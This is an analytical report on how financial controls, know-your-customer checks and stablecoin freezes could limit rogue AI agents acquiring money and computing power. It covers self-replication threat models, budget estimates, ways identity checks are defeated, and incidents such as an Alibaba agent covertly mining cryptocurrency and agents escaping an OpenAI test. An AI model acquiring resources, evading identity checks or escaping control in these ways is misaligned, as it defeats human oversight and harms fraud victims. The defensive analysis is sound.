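# Financial controls and know-your-customer rules as limits on resource acquisition by rogue AI agents

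## What a rogue AI agent would have to buy and which checks it would meet

A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts against the will of its developer or operator and under no person's control. If nobody pays for the computers it runs on, it must obtain money, computing power, accounts and perhaps human helpers by itself, which AI safety researchers call resource acquisition. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists obtaining money or computing power among four capabilities that an agent would need to copy itself and survive "in the wild".

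Banks, card companies and cryptocurrency firms already have extensive systems for refusing customers, monitoring payments and freezing funds. Governments built these systems to stop money launderers, terrorists and sanctioned states, so they designed them on the assumption that a human is behind each transaction. The rules described here are mostly American, but most other countries have similar ones because the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets common standards.

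### What counts as rogue

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, use "rogue" only for AI that has escaped human control and pursues its own goals. They treat misuse, in which a person uses AI agents to commit fraud or break into computers, as a separate category. The distinction matters for controls because a fraudster's agent has a person behind it who has a passport and a bank account and whom police can arrest.

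A lawful agent that spends its owner's money differs from a rogue agent because it has an owner whose name the bank has on file and who will complain when money goes missing. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in commerce between agents, defines an autonomous financial agent as software, built on a large language model, that holds funds or payment credentials, plans and carries out transactions without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. It grades financial agents by autonomy. At Level 0 the agent only gives advice, at Level 1 humans approve the exceptions, at Level 2 they review its work occasionally, and at Level 3 they set goals and limits without reviewing individual payments. A Level 3 agent and a rogue one might send identical payments.

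Some agents could fall between these cases. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own running and can move between computers, so that no single company can easily shut it down. Someone might release one on purpose, for profit or as an open-ended experiment, and then lose interest. Nobody would then control the agent, but it would not clearly be defying anyone. Whether to call it rogue is partly a matter of taste. The label makes little difference to the firms it deals with, because it has bills and no sponsor, as a rogue agent would. As of April 2026, Qu and colleagues thought that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet.

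### Get money, hold it, move it, turn it into computing power

An AI agent that funds itself has to get money, hold it, transfer it to a seller and receive computing power in return, and it has to repeat these steps each time rent is due. Different firms are involved at each step.

The first party to deal with the agent is whoever pays it, which could be a freelance marketplace, a publishing platform that shares its revenue, a trading venue, or the victim of a theft. Sometimes nobody pays it. Marino and Juels recount that researchers at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, found that an agent they were developing had opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency (earn coins by doing computation) without being told to. That agent was still in its developers' hands, so it was not rogue in the sense used here, but it had found a source of income with no paying customer.

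To hold money, a rogue AI agent would normally need an account at a bank, a payment company or a cryptocurrency exchange. To move it, the agent would use a bank, a card network or a money transmitter. It would then buy from a cloud company, a reseller of that company's machines, or a firm that sells access to AI models by the query. If the seller takes only ordinary money and the agent holds cryptocurrency, it would also need an off-ramp, which is a service, usually an exchange, that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money.

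Cryptocurrency can shorten this chain. Qu and colleagues point out that some sellers of model access and some cloud services already accept it. An agent that earned cryptocurrency, kept it under its own key and spent it with such a seller might never apply for a bank account, and the seller of computing power would then be the only firm left to ask who the customer is. Qu and colleagues also note that the agent still depends on its host. If the host shuts down its machine, the agent's money does not help unless a copy is already running elsewhere. Financial rules would not constrain an agent that broke into other people's servers and paid for nothing.

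### Who can refuse, watch or freeze

A bank account is a record in the bank's books of what the bank owes the customer. The customer can only send instructions, which the bank can carry out or decline. A card payment is one such instruction. It passes from the merchant's bank through a card network to the bank that issued the card, and each of these firms can see it and decline it. An account at a cryptocurrency exchange works much like a bank account, because the exchange usually holds the coins and the customer has a claim on them.

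A self-custodied wallet consists of a private key (a long string of characters that works like a password) and an address computed from that key, which works like an account number. Whoever holds the key can spend the coins. Creating a wallet requires only a few lines of code and no one's permission, so software can do it as easily as a person can. Transactions go onto a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep synchronized, and generally no one can stop or reverse them.

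| Where the money sits | Who can refuse the customer | Who can watch | Who can freeze or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account | The bank | The bank | The bank, by its own decision or under an official order |
| Card payment | The bank that issues the card | The issuing bank, the card network, the merchant's bank | Any of these firms, payment by payment |
| Exchange account | The exchange | The exchange; the public sees coins going in and out | The exchange |
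| Self-custodied wallet, ordinary cryptocurrency | Nobody | Anyone, though the ledger shows addresses and not names | Nobody |
| Self-custodied wallet, stablecoins | Nobody | Anyone, on the same terms | The issuer, if it has built in the power to do so |

Stablecoins, the tokens in the bottom row, hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. A company issues them through a smart contract, a blockchain program that records who owns them, and can give itself the power to freeze them in that program's code. Many issuers deal directly with a small number of large companies, often exchanges, which pass the coins on to everyone else, according to *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program* (2026), a rule proposed by the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and four other regulators. Under the proposal, an issuer would have to identify its direct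 customers but not later holders.

Stablecoin issuers would have to be able to freeze coins held by people they would not have to identify. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) explains that a companion proposal would require issuers to have the technology to block, freeze and reject transfers, including those between later holders, and that some issuers already have it. Issuers would also have to obey lawful orders to seize or destroy coins, according to Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). In late August 2026 the consultancy BDO still listed the companion rule as a proposal, with the final version due to take effect by January 18, 2027.

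A stablecoin issuer could freeze the coins of a holder it had never identified. This makes freezing fairly well suited to an agent with no legal name, since it requires only an address. But someone still has to work out that the address belongs to a rogue agent before the coins move on. Marino and Juels are unimpressed by the record so far, because stablecoins remain popular with money launderers even though issuers can freeze them. Launderers also use mixers, services that pool many people's coins so that payments become hard to link.

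### From application to closed account

Firms use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, before and while serving them. Under the American rule, eCFR's *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, a bank must collect a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before opening an account. It must then verify these details, either from documents such as a passport or by other means, such as comparing them with a credit bureau's records, until it can "form a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity" of the customer. It may finish this a reasonable time after opening, so an account can be live before the check is complete. The bank must also compare the customer with government lists of terrorists. Its written procedures must set out what happens if verification fails, including when to refuse the account,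 what the customer may do in the meantime, when to close the account and when to file a suspicious activity report with the government. The bank must keep the identifying details for five years after the account closes. It can open an account without meeting the customer in person, provided its procedures address the added risk. Many exchanges count as money transmitters, which have lighter duties. FinCEN notes that these firms do not have to run a full identification programme, though they must collect identifying details for transfers above $3,000 and sometimes verify them.

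While the account is open, anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require financial firms to identify customers, watch payments and report suspicion. In the United States, these rules rest on a group of statutes called the Bank Secrecy Act. The four pillars of a firm's AML programme are internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. Congress added the duty to identify customers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 (Federal Register, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*, 2026). The reports that firms must file on large cash transactions would miss an AI agent, because they cover the physical transfer of notes and coins. Firms would still have to report suspicious activity, but a modest income followed by a monthly cloud bill is not suspicious on its face.

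Sanctions lists name people, companies and governments with whom business is forbidden. The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, keeps the main US lists, which bind every US person, not only banks. The stablecoin proposal would require issuers to run a sanctions programme with five elements, which Business Law Today's *From Money Transmitters to PPSIs* gives as management commitment, risk assessment, internal controls, testing and training. The programme is meant to match customers and payments against the lists. A newly escaped agent would not be on any of them, and the lists could restrict it only after somebody had traced an account or address to it and persuaded a government to act.

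FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) states that when a customer is a company, covered firms must obtain, verify and record the identity of its beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls it. Venkataraman (2026), in *The Beneficial Ownership Intake the Commercial Bank Still Has to Run*, a software vendor's blog post, summarises the tests as a 25 percent ownership stake or substantial control. If a rogue agent used a company as its front, a bank would use this check to look for a human behind the company, but American authorities have recently loosened the rules. Since March 2025 domestic companies no longer have to report their owners to the government, so only the bank's own check remains. In February 2026 FinCEN also stopped requiring banks to repeat that check for every new account, as DLA Piper's *FinCEN issues exceptive relief from beneficial ownership identification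 and verification requirements* (2026) describes.

### Why software cannot be the customer

US bank rules, as published by FFIEC, the council of US bank examiners, define a customer as "a person that opens a new account". The eCFR's *General definitions* defines "person" to include individuals, corporations, partnerships, trusts, various other groups and "all entities cognizable as legal personalities". Software fits none of these categories, and courts and legislatures do not treat an AI system as a legal actor. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a judge allowed a product liability claim over a chatbot to proceed against its developers.

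The rules do cover groups without legal personality. When someone opens an account for a group such as a civic club, that individual is the customer, according to QuickCEN's *31 CFR 1020.100 Definitions*. By the same logic, the customer for an AI agent's account would be the human who opened it. Banks therefore keep their identification duties when customers hand over their finances to agents. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* makes this point and calls for "know your agent" rules.

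Every lawful account has a person or a company behind it. If a rogue agent is using one, either the identity on file is false, the agent has taken over someone else's account, or a person is helping it, knowingly or not. Banks already know all three failures from human fraud, which should make the controls somewhat easier to test.

This could change without anyone amending the banking rules, because the definition of "person" is open-ended. If a legislature gave AI systems some form of legal personality, they would probably fall within it. Qu and colleagues discuss a limited version, in which people could sue an agent, and courts could fine it and require it to carry insurance. They worry that this would shield the humans who profit from the agent. They prefer to attach duties to the agent's assets, which could be frozen or seized, and to keep the people who deploy it liable.

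### Stop, slow or leave a trail

A check can stop a rogue agent, slow it, or only leave a trail. It stops the agent only if it closes every route to the resource, so one bank's refusal is not enough if another bank accepts the agent. It slows the agent if each attempt takes more time or money. It leaves a trail if investigators can later reconstruct what happened and find whatever is still running.

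A control can meet one of these standards and fail another. Anyone can use a public blockchain, but it keeps a record of every payment. That record may not show whether a human or a machine made the payment. If a forged document passes an identity check, the check has stopped nothing, and the records it leaves may lead to an innocent person. A stablecoin freeze can completely immobilise the money without revealing who held it.

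Slowing sounds like the consolation prize, but against software that copies itself it may decide the outcome. Qu and colleagues express persistence as a race:

$$\lambda_{\text{spawn}} > \lambda_{\text{takedown}}$$

Here λ_spawn is the rate at which new working copies come online, and λ_takedown is the rate at which defenders shut copies down. If opening accounts with cloud companies is what limits the agent's spread, a check that doubles the time each account takes would halve λ_spawn. That could reverse the inequality even if the check permanently barred no copies. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, likewise asks only for enough friction at chokepoints, the few firms through which most payments pass. Qu and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that central control affects the "prevalence, not existence"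 of self-sovereign agents. They argue from what is possible, not from measurements, so their case gives good reason to doubt that any control will stop every agent but little basis for estimating how many would get through.

Record-keeping is the standard whose value changes most when the customer is an AI agent. Records deter human criminals partly because they can lead to prison. An agent can't be imprisoned, and whether the prospect of being traced would change its behavior is unknown. The value of its records depends on whether they lead to a server that can be switched off, a wallet that can be frozen or a human helper who can be questioned. Five years of stored records suit a prosecutor, but tracing an agent also has to be fast, because a copy that started running elsewhere last week may already have a different host and wallet.

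## Estimating what a rogue agent needs and what it could earn

A rogue agent can restart on a new host only if it can pay for one, so how quickly it escapes investigators depends partly on its budget. Nobody knows what that budget would be, but rough numbers help an assessor because a control that might stop an agent from renting one machine may do little against an agent that rents thousands, and vice versa.

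### When an agent pays its own way

Qu and colleagues count an agent as self-funding when its expected revenue over some period, such as a week, at least covers its running costs over the same period:

$$C_{\text{cloud}} + C_{\text{inf}} + C_{\text{tx}} + C_{\text{tool}} + C_{\text{retry}} \leq \mathbb{E}[R]$$

On the right, E[R] is the expected revenue. The terms on the left are the agent's costs: C_cloud for rented servers and storage, C_inf for inference (running the AI model), C_tx for fees on cryptocurrency payments, C_tool for outside software and services, and C_retry for failed attempts.

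Financial controls change several terms in this sum, though they have no term of their own. A freelance marketplace that bans the agent lowers R. An identity check that takes the agent several tries adds to C_retry. A frozen wallet removes the savings the agent would have used in a bad month. Those savings matter because the condition only concerns averages, so an agent whose income comes in a few large payments could satisfy it over a year and still be unable to pay its rent in some months.

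Break-even marks the second of four levels on the way to a fully self-sovereign agent. At Level 1, the agent can browse the web, write code and call other software, but a human sponsor supplies its accounts and computing power and can shut it down by withdrawing them. At Level 2, the agent controls its own funds and covers its own costs, but it still depends on one host or one identity-checked account. At Level 3, it can rent new machines, transfer its keys and memory to them and resume work there, so shutting down any one copy no longer ends it. At Level 4, it can also revise its own strategies and code, test the changes and undo any that make things worse. It would need that ability once platforms started to block the way it earned money.

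The race between starting copies and shutting them down also begins at Level 3, and the agent's income limits how fast it can add copies. Suppose each copy earns a surplus of $1,000 a month and a new copy costs $14,600 to set up. Each copy could then fund another roughly every 15 months, so defenders who took a year on average to find and shut down a copy would still shrink the population. Slow enforcement can therefore be enough against a barely profitable agent, but not against one that has a high profit margin or has just stolen a large sum.

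The way the copies share money affects how hard it is to freeze. Qu and colleagues describe agents that share one wallet, agents that keep separate wallets, and agents that keep separate wallets but pay part of any surplus to their developer. Freezing a shared wallet that holds stablecoins could leave every copy unable to pay, whereas investigators would have to find each separate wallet. Qu and colleagues expect the arrangements that benefit a developer to appear first, but their prediction concerns agents released for profit. An agent that had escaped its developer would have no reason to pay that developer.

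### One server or ten thousand chips

An agent that carries its own model needs GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models. Rental prices vary by chip, seller and contract, so take an illustrative $2.50 an hour for an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre GPU. A standard server holds eight of them. Running one all month, which is 730 hours, costs:

$$8 \times \$2.50 \times 730 = \$14{,}600$$

Now suppose that the agent wants 10,000 H100-equivalents, meaning as much computing power as 10,000 of these chips would provide. A year has 8,760 hours, so the annual bill is:

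$$10{,}000 \times \$2.50 \times 8{,}760 = \$219 \text{ million}$$

That is $600,000 a day. Both bills move in proportion to the rental price, so if the price halves, they halve too.

Few people at a bank or cloud company would question a bill of $14,600 a month, because many small software firms have similar bills. Controls that flag unusually large payments would miss it. A single sizeable theft could cover the bill for years, so monitoring the agent's income might not help much either. The remaining defences are an identity check when the agent opens its account and a quick shutdown once someone reports it.

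An agent spending $219 million a year has to bring in, convert and pay out $600,000 every day, so banks, exchanges and stablecoin issuers have far more activity to notice. Relatively few companies could rent it 10,000 chips, and their sales staff would expect to know who was buying. The best defence at this scale is to watch large flows of money and large sales of computing power. The agent could rent the chips as 1,250 separate servers, each with an ordinary-looking bill of $14,600 a month. But it would then need many customer accounts, and if the firms involved shared information, investigators who found one account could look for others with the same wallet, documents or payment pattern.

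In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, examined whether rogue agents could reach the larger scale. Its example of income was business email fraud, in which a fraudster impersonates a supplier or an executive and persuades a company to send money to the wrong account. METR estimated that agents with 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which is the same order of magnitude as the $219 million bill. It thought agents might get hardware through front companies or by buying consumer graphics cards instead of data-centre chips. METR found no decisive barrier, but its staff disagreed on whether a rogue population would grow past 10,000 H100-equivalents.

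METR assumed the 5% share to calculate how much money would follow from it. No one has measured what share agents could win, and they would be competing with established criminal gangs for the same victims. Stolen money also has to get through banks before anyone can spend it, and some is lost or recalled on the way. But the models of 2024 were much weaker than those of 2026. The analysis is more reliable as a list of the steps an agent would have to complete than as evidence of what agents can do today.

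### Earning money by working

The Remote Labor Index is the closest thing to a measurement of what agents could earn honestly. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, built the test with the data company Scale AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had completed for clients. They cover 23 kinds of work on the freelance marketplace Upwork, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours. The median price was $200, but a few expensive projects raised the average to $632.60.

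Each agent receives the client's brief and files and produces finished work. Human evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which the agent's work was at least as good as the human's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. Qu and colleagues cite this figure as a reason to doubt that agents can support themselves yet.

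It is now out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for its Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In July 2026 some press reports gave Fable 5 slightly higher scores, such as 16.1% in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, US export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, its score would have been 14.6%. The 15.8% score would match 38 successes out of all 240.

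Better models account for only part of the gain. The newer agents also had up to 24 hours per project, a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. An agent relying on its own income would have to pay for all of this.

The budgets allow a rough test of whether a model would break even. The Center for AI Safety let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50. If the projects a model completes successfully have the same average price as the whole set, $632.60, its expected revenue per attempt is that price times its automation rate.

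| Model | Automation rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Most it could spend per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |

On these figures the three models are near break-even. Their actual costs were probably lower and their margins higher, because the Center for AI Safety set the spending limits so that most projects would not reach them. However, the assumption about prices could make the earnings estimates too high. If the agents mostly succeeded on small jobs, Fable 5 might earn closer to $32 per attempt, which is 15.8% of the median price. The agents probably did not succeed only on small jobs, because the Center for AI Safety found that success did not fall as projects took humans longer.

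An agent that rented its own server would face the $14,600 bill whether or not it found work. At the average price, it would need about 23 accepted projects a month. That means about 146 attempts, or five a day, at Fable 5's success rate, and would have meant more than 900 at the 2.5% rate of October 2025. Paying for 10,000 H100-equivalents this way would take about 29,000 completed projects a month, which would probably push down the price per project. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, predicts that competition among agents will push pay for gig work down to subsistence, with little left over.

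These estimates probably overstate what an agent could earn in some ways and understate it in others. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in such tests are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole job. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require dealing with people, but a freelancer has to find clients, answer their questions and persuade them to pay. A freelance marketplace might also ask for proof of identity. On the other hand, the index also excludes back-end software development, because evaluators could not easily judge it in a web browser, and coding is among the things agents do best. A sensible agent would also avoid jobs it was bad at. Qu and colleagues argue that this would be enough, since an agent can survive on one narrow line of work, or on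 work that pays only some of the time.

Agents are worse at judging whether a particular piece of work will be accepted. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators about older models' work. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while humans had accepted 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its crude 3D model. An agent with judgement this poor would deliver a lot of bad work, and refunds and complaints would reduce its income.

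Cheaper agents may need much less. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's claim on LinkedIn that his agent published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite the AI company MiniMax, which puts the cost of running one of its models at about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or $168 for a full week. If both figures are right, an agent with those earnings and costs would just about cover its inference. Both sources have an interest in the result, though, and a marketplace or publisher can end this kind of income by closing an account. The agent in this example would also buy its model access from a company instead of facing a $14,600 bill, and that company could cut it off.

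Newer models would probably do better than Fable 5 did in July. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a different test of professional work, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 45.9% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra 42.6%. These scores cannot be compared with Remote Labor Index scores because the tasks and marking differ, and passing a task does not mean a client would have paid for the work.

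### Earning money by stealing

If honest work pays badly, crime becomes more attractive. Qu and colleagues worry that even a self-sovereign agent built for harmless purposes could drift into crime if it kept finding that crime paid better. Hyperdimensional expects many self-sovereign agents to commit crimes or help others to.

Smart contracts can hold large sums of cryptocurrency, and a mistake in a contract's code may let an outsider withdraw them. *AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits* (Anthropic, December 2025) tested how much AI agents could take from such contracts, using simulated copies of real blockchains so that no one lost money. In one test, agents tried to attack contracts that real thieves had robbed after the models' training data ended, a restriction meant to ensure that the models had not read about the thefts. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5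 together produced attacks worth $4.6 million.

The $4.6 million would pay for one eight-GPU server for 26 years, or for 10,000 H100-equivalents for just under eight days. But every contract in that test was known to have a flaw worth exploiting, and a rogue agent would have to find such contracts before other thieves did or the owners fixed them. In Anthropic's other test, which was closer to that situation, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 searched 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, and the resulting attacks were worth $3,694. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 in model fees.

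That leaves a profit of $218, which would cover about eleven hours of the eight-GPU server. In late 2025, then, indiscriminate searching roughly broke even before laundering costs. I don't expect that result to last, because neither revenue nor costs are stable. Models have improved since, and Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that Anthropic's Mythos model has found and exploited previously unknown software flaws without human help. But defenders can run the same searches, and a contract's owner can check it before putting any money in.

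A theft might also bring in enough for years of rent in a single transaction, whereas a freelancing agent collects many small payments and loses them gradually if a control works. Freezing stolen money in the first hours may therefore matter more than any later check on spending.

### What agents have done so far

ROME, an AI agent from Alibaba, started mining cryptocurrency while it was being trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. Its developers describe the episode in *Let It Flow* (2025). Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, and the developers at first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker. The alerts kept returning, so they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the traffic coincided with periods when the agent was running code. Mining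 did not help with its assigned tasks. The agent had also opened a tunnel, a remote-access connection from an Alibaba server to an outside address, which could have let traffic get around the firewall's protections.

ROME used its developers' GPUs, so its cloud cost in the break-even condition was zero and anything it mined would have been profit. Banks and exchanges had no payment to check, so the firewall caught ROME instead. The developers could stop it because the machines were theirs.

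Spore.fun, a public experiment that Marvin Tong of the blockchain project Phala Network developed and launched in 2024, comes much closer to an agent that supports itself. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes agents that have their own wallets and social media accounts, launch cryptocurrency tokens to pay their running costs and breed successors. They keep their keys in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip that even the person who deployed the agent cannot look into. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent may produce two offspring once the total value of its token reaches a threshold, which was 500,000 at the time, and the token's owners vote on what the offspring will be like.

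According to *Conversable Complexity* (2026), market prices, online attention and dealings with humans and other agents determine which agents survive, not the designers. Some agents survived and others died out, and Hu and Fangting report that some exploited quirks in the platform's rules.

Spore.fun shows that software can hold money and spend it to keep itself running, but it is weaker evidence that a rogue agent could do the same. The income comes from people speculating on a token. The token's total value, calculated as its price multiplied by every token that could ever exist, can be far more than the agent could raise by selling its share. Qu and colleagues note that most projects of this kind depend on a single source of income, usually novelty tokens, so a platform could cut them off by changing its policies. A rogue agent might also find it hard to attract speculators without alerting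 investigators.

Hu and Fangting argue that an agent on a blockchain merely freezes when its wallet is empty, and that anyone who sends it money can restart it, even decades later. By contrast, if an agent on an ordinary cloud server ran out of money, the host would eventually delete its files. Hu and Fangting expect attempts to control blockchain agents to focus on the services around them, such as websites that could stop listing them and stablecoin issuers that could freeze their funds.

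In a June 2026 review for the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts, a research group spanning several universities, Allen and colleagues use the term "unstoppable autonomous agent" for an agent that nobody can shut down, whether someone released it deliberately or it escaped. They report that existing models could copy themselves on the same machine but could not yet complete every step of copying themselves to outside infrastructure, and that identity checks were a particular difficulty. They base this on RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark that tested much weaker models than those now available.

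Allen and colleagues also see a gap in the law. Under guidance that FinCEN issued in 2013, people who merely use cryptocurrency are not money transmitters, while firms that exchange or issue it are. Regulators therefore concentrate on the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, which an agent that pays other agents directly may never reach. Allen and colleagues think it is unclear whom the authorities would act against if no human directs the agent's payments.

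The agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in July 2026 did not have to get past any of these financial controls. According to Hyperdimensional, they exploited flaws in the test environment, reached the internet and broke into the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without any human's knowledge or approval. The model behind them ran on OpenAI's computers, and the agents did not copy it elsewhere or try to obtain replacement computing power, so OpenAI could in principle have stopped them by switching off its machines. Hyperdimensional calls them rogue but not sovereign.

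Hyperdimensional predicts that later agents will behave differently, because an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to protect its access to computing power and money. The July incident is weak evidence either way, because those agents were already running on computing power that OpenAI paid for.

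## Testing identity checks on new accounts

An assessor can judge how identity checks would work against software by going through an application in order and asking, after each step, what the firm knows and what it is still assuming.

### What a bank learns at each step

A bank that opens accounts online may ask applicants to photograph a passport or driving licence, and software then compares the picture with genuine examples of that document. A pass shows that the picture looks like a real document, but not who sent it. IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a joint warning by several governments on the website of the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, reports that North Korean workers have registered on job platforms with images of identity documents that other people supplied. A forgery detector cannot catch this when the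 documents are genuine. Many passports also contain a chip whose data the issuing government has signed digitally. This makes forgery much harder, but a borrowed passport would still pass because its chip is valid.

The bank then asks for a selfie or a short video. Software compares the face with the photograph on the document, and a liveness test checks for signs of a living person rather than a printed photo, a mask or a generated video. A pass means that somebody who resembles the document's holder was probably in front of the camera for a few seconds. The bank assumes that the same person will use the account afterwards. The bank can be wrong because the software accepted a generated face, or because a real person passed the check and then handed the account over. Better liveness software helps only in the first case.

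Next, the bank compares the name, address, date of birth and identification number with the records of a credit bureau or a government. A match shows that the details belong to one real person, but not that the applicant is that person, so a complete set of stolen details passes. A synthetic identity, which combines real details with invented ones, should fail more often because no record matches all of it. But credit bureaus build their records from what lenders report, so a synthetic identity that has borrowed and repaid for a few years may have a record of its own.

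The bank also screens the name against sanctions lists. CBS News' *Treasury sanctions 10 North Koreans and Russians over IT worker fraud scheme* describes a Russian intermediary, Vitold Obertas, who had converted nearly $2 million in cryptocurrency for North Korean officials since January 2025. The Treasury sanctioned him in October 2026, so he had been active for about 21 months before that listing could alert a bank. If an applicant uses a stolen identity, the bank screens the victim's name and learns even less about the applicant.

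If the applicant is a company, the bank also has to identify its beneficial owners. American banks can generally rely on the company's own statement about who these people are, unless they know something that casts doubt on it.

The bank then rates the customer's risk based on their country, line of business and expected payments, and whether anyone has met them in person. The rating determines how much more evidence the bank asks for and how soon it reviews the account. Much of this information comes from the applicant. A one-person software consultancy with a modest income and a cloud bill would probably get a low rating, and a language model could describe such a business as well as its owner could. Later reviews are more useful because the bank can compare the applicant's story with months of account activity.

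Even when every step works as designed, identity checks establish who applied for an account, but not who operates it afterwards. With a human customer, the difference is usually small. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for AI agents, notes that anyone with a copy of an agent's software or access key can replicate the agent indefinitely, and that the copies cannot be told apart cryptographically. A bank that approved one customer could therefore be serving many copies of the same program.

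### What agents have managed in tests

RepliBench, which AISI released in April 2025, measures the skills an AI agent would need to copy itself across the internet. Its 20 evaluations cover obtaining a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it, and staying there. The tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing financial services' KYC checks.

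The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for newer models on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models had succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worse at copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

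The 60% average is compatible with the finding, which Allen and colleagues took from the earlier RepliBench results, that identity checks were a particular difficulty. A model could average 60% over many tasks while failing most identity checks, and the published average doesn't include a separate pass rate for them. The tasks are also simplified versions of the real ones, and the UK AI Security Institute thought models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. But its results cover no model released after October 2025, and the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold between then and July 2026. Today's pass rate is therefore unknown and probably rising. A bank could learn more by letting an agent apply to a copy of its own system and recording the step at which each application fails.

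Evidence about forged documents and synthetic faces similarly shows that they are in use, but not how often they succeed. Todd Hemmen, an FBI cyber official, said in July 2026 that North Korean workers were using AI to write CVs, make identity documents, take part in video interviews and generate convincing deepfakes, according to IBTimes UK's *FBI Probe Reveals North Korean IT Contractor Worked for US Federal Agency*. Calculating a success rate would also require counting rejected applications, and those records are scattered among the firms that turned the applicants down.

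### North Korea's remote workers

The closest thing to a real test of long-lasting false identities is the North Korean government's use of IT workers who win remote jobs under other people's names and send their pay home. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), a report by eleven governments, puts 1,000 to 1,500 of these workers in China and others in at least seven more countries. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, speaks of "thousands" of workers in Volz's New York Times report, *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*.

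The US Treasury says the schemes generated nearly $800 million in 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *Multiple Governments Issue Joint Alert on North Korean IT Workers*. If 4,000 workers had earned all of that, each would have made $200,000. Either there are more workers than that, or many hold several jobs at once, or the total includes more than salaries. The cases that reach American courts are far smaller:

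| Scheme | Years | US firms | Earnings | Average per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | 2021–2024 | more than 100 | more than $5 million | $50,000 |
| Cases announced in November 2025 | several schemes | more than 136 | more than $2.2 million | $16,000 |
| Ohio indictment, October 2026 | 2019–2025 | about 70 | more than $3 million | $43,000 |
| Knoot, Nashville | 2022–2023 | at least 4 | more than $250,000 | $62,000 |

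The averages are rough because prosecutors give most of these figures as minimums. Still, they suggest that many workers kept their jobs for months. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that the Wangs' scheme used the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Announces Major Enforcement Actions Targeting North Korean Remote IT Worker Schemes* gives more than 18 identities for the November 2025 cases. So a few dozen identities can be enough to get jobs at over a hundred firms.

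In the Nashville case, the Justice Department says firms sent laptops addressed to "Andrew M." to Knoot's homes. Knoot installed remote-access software that made a worker in China appear to be working from Nashville. The firms paid more than $250,000 over about 13 months, or roughly $19,000 a month. Before anyone took a share, that would have covered the $14,600 monthly rent of an eight-GPU server.

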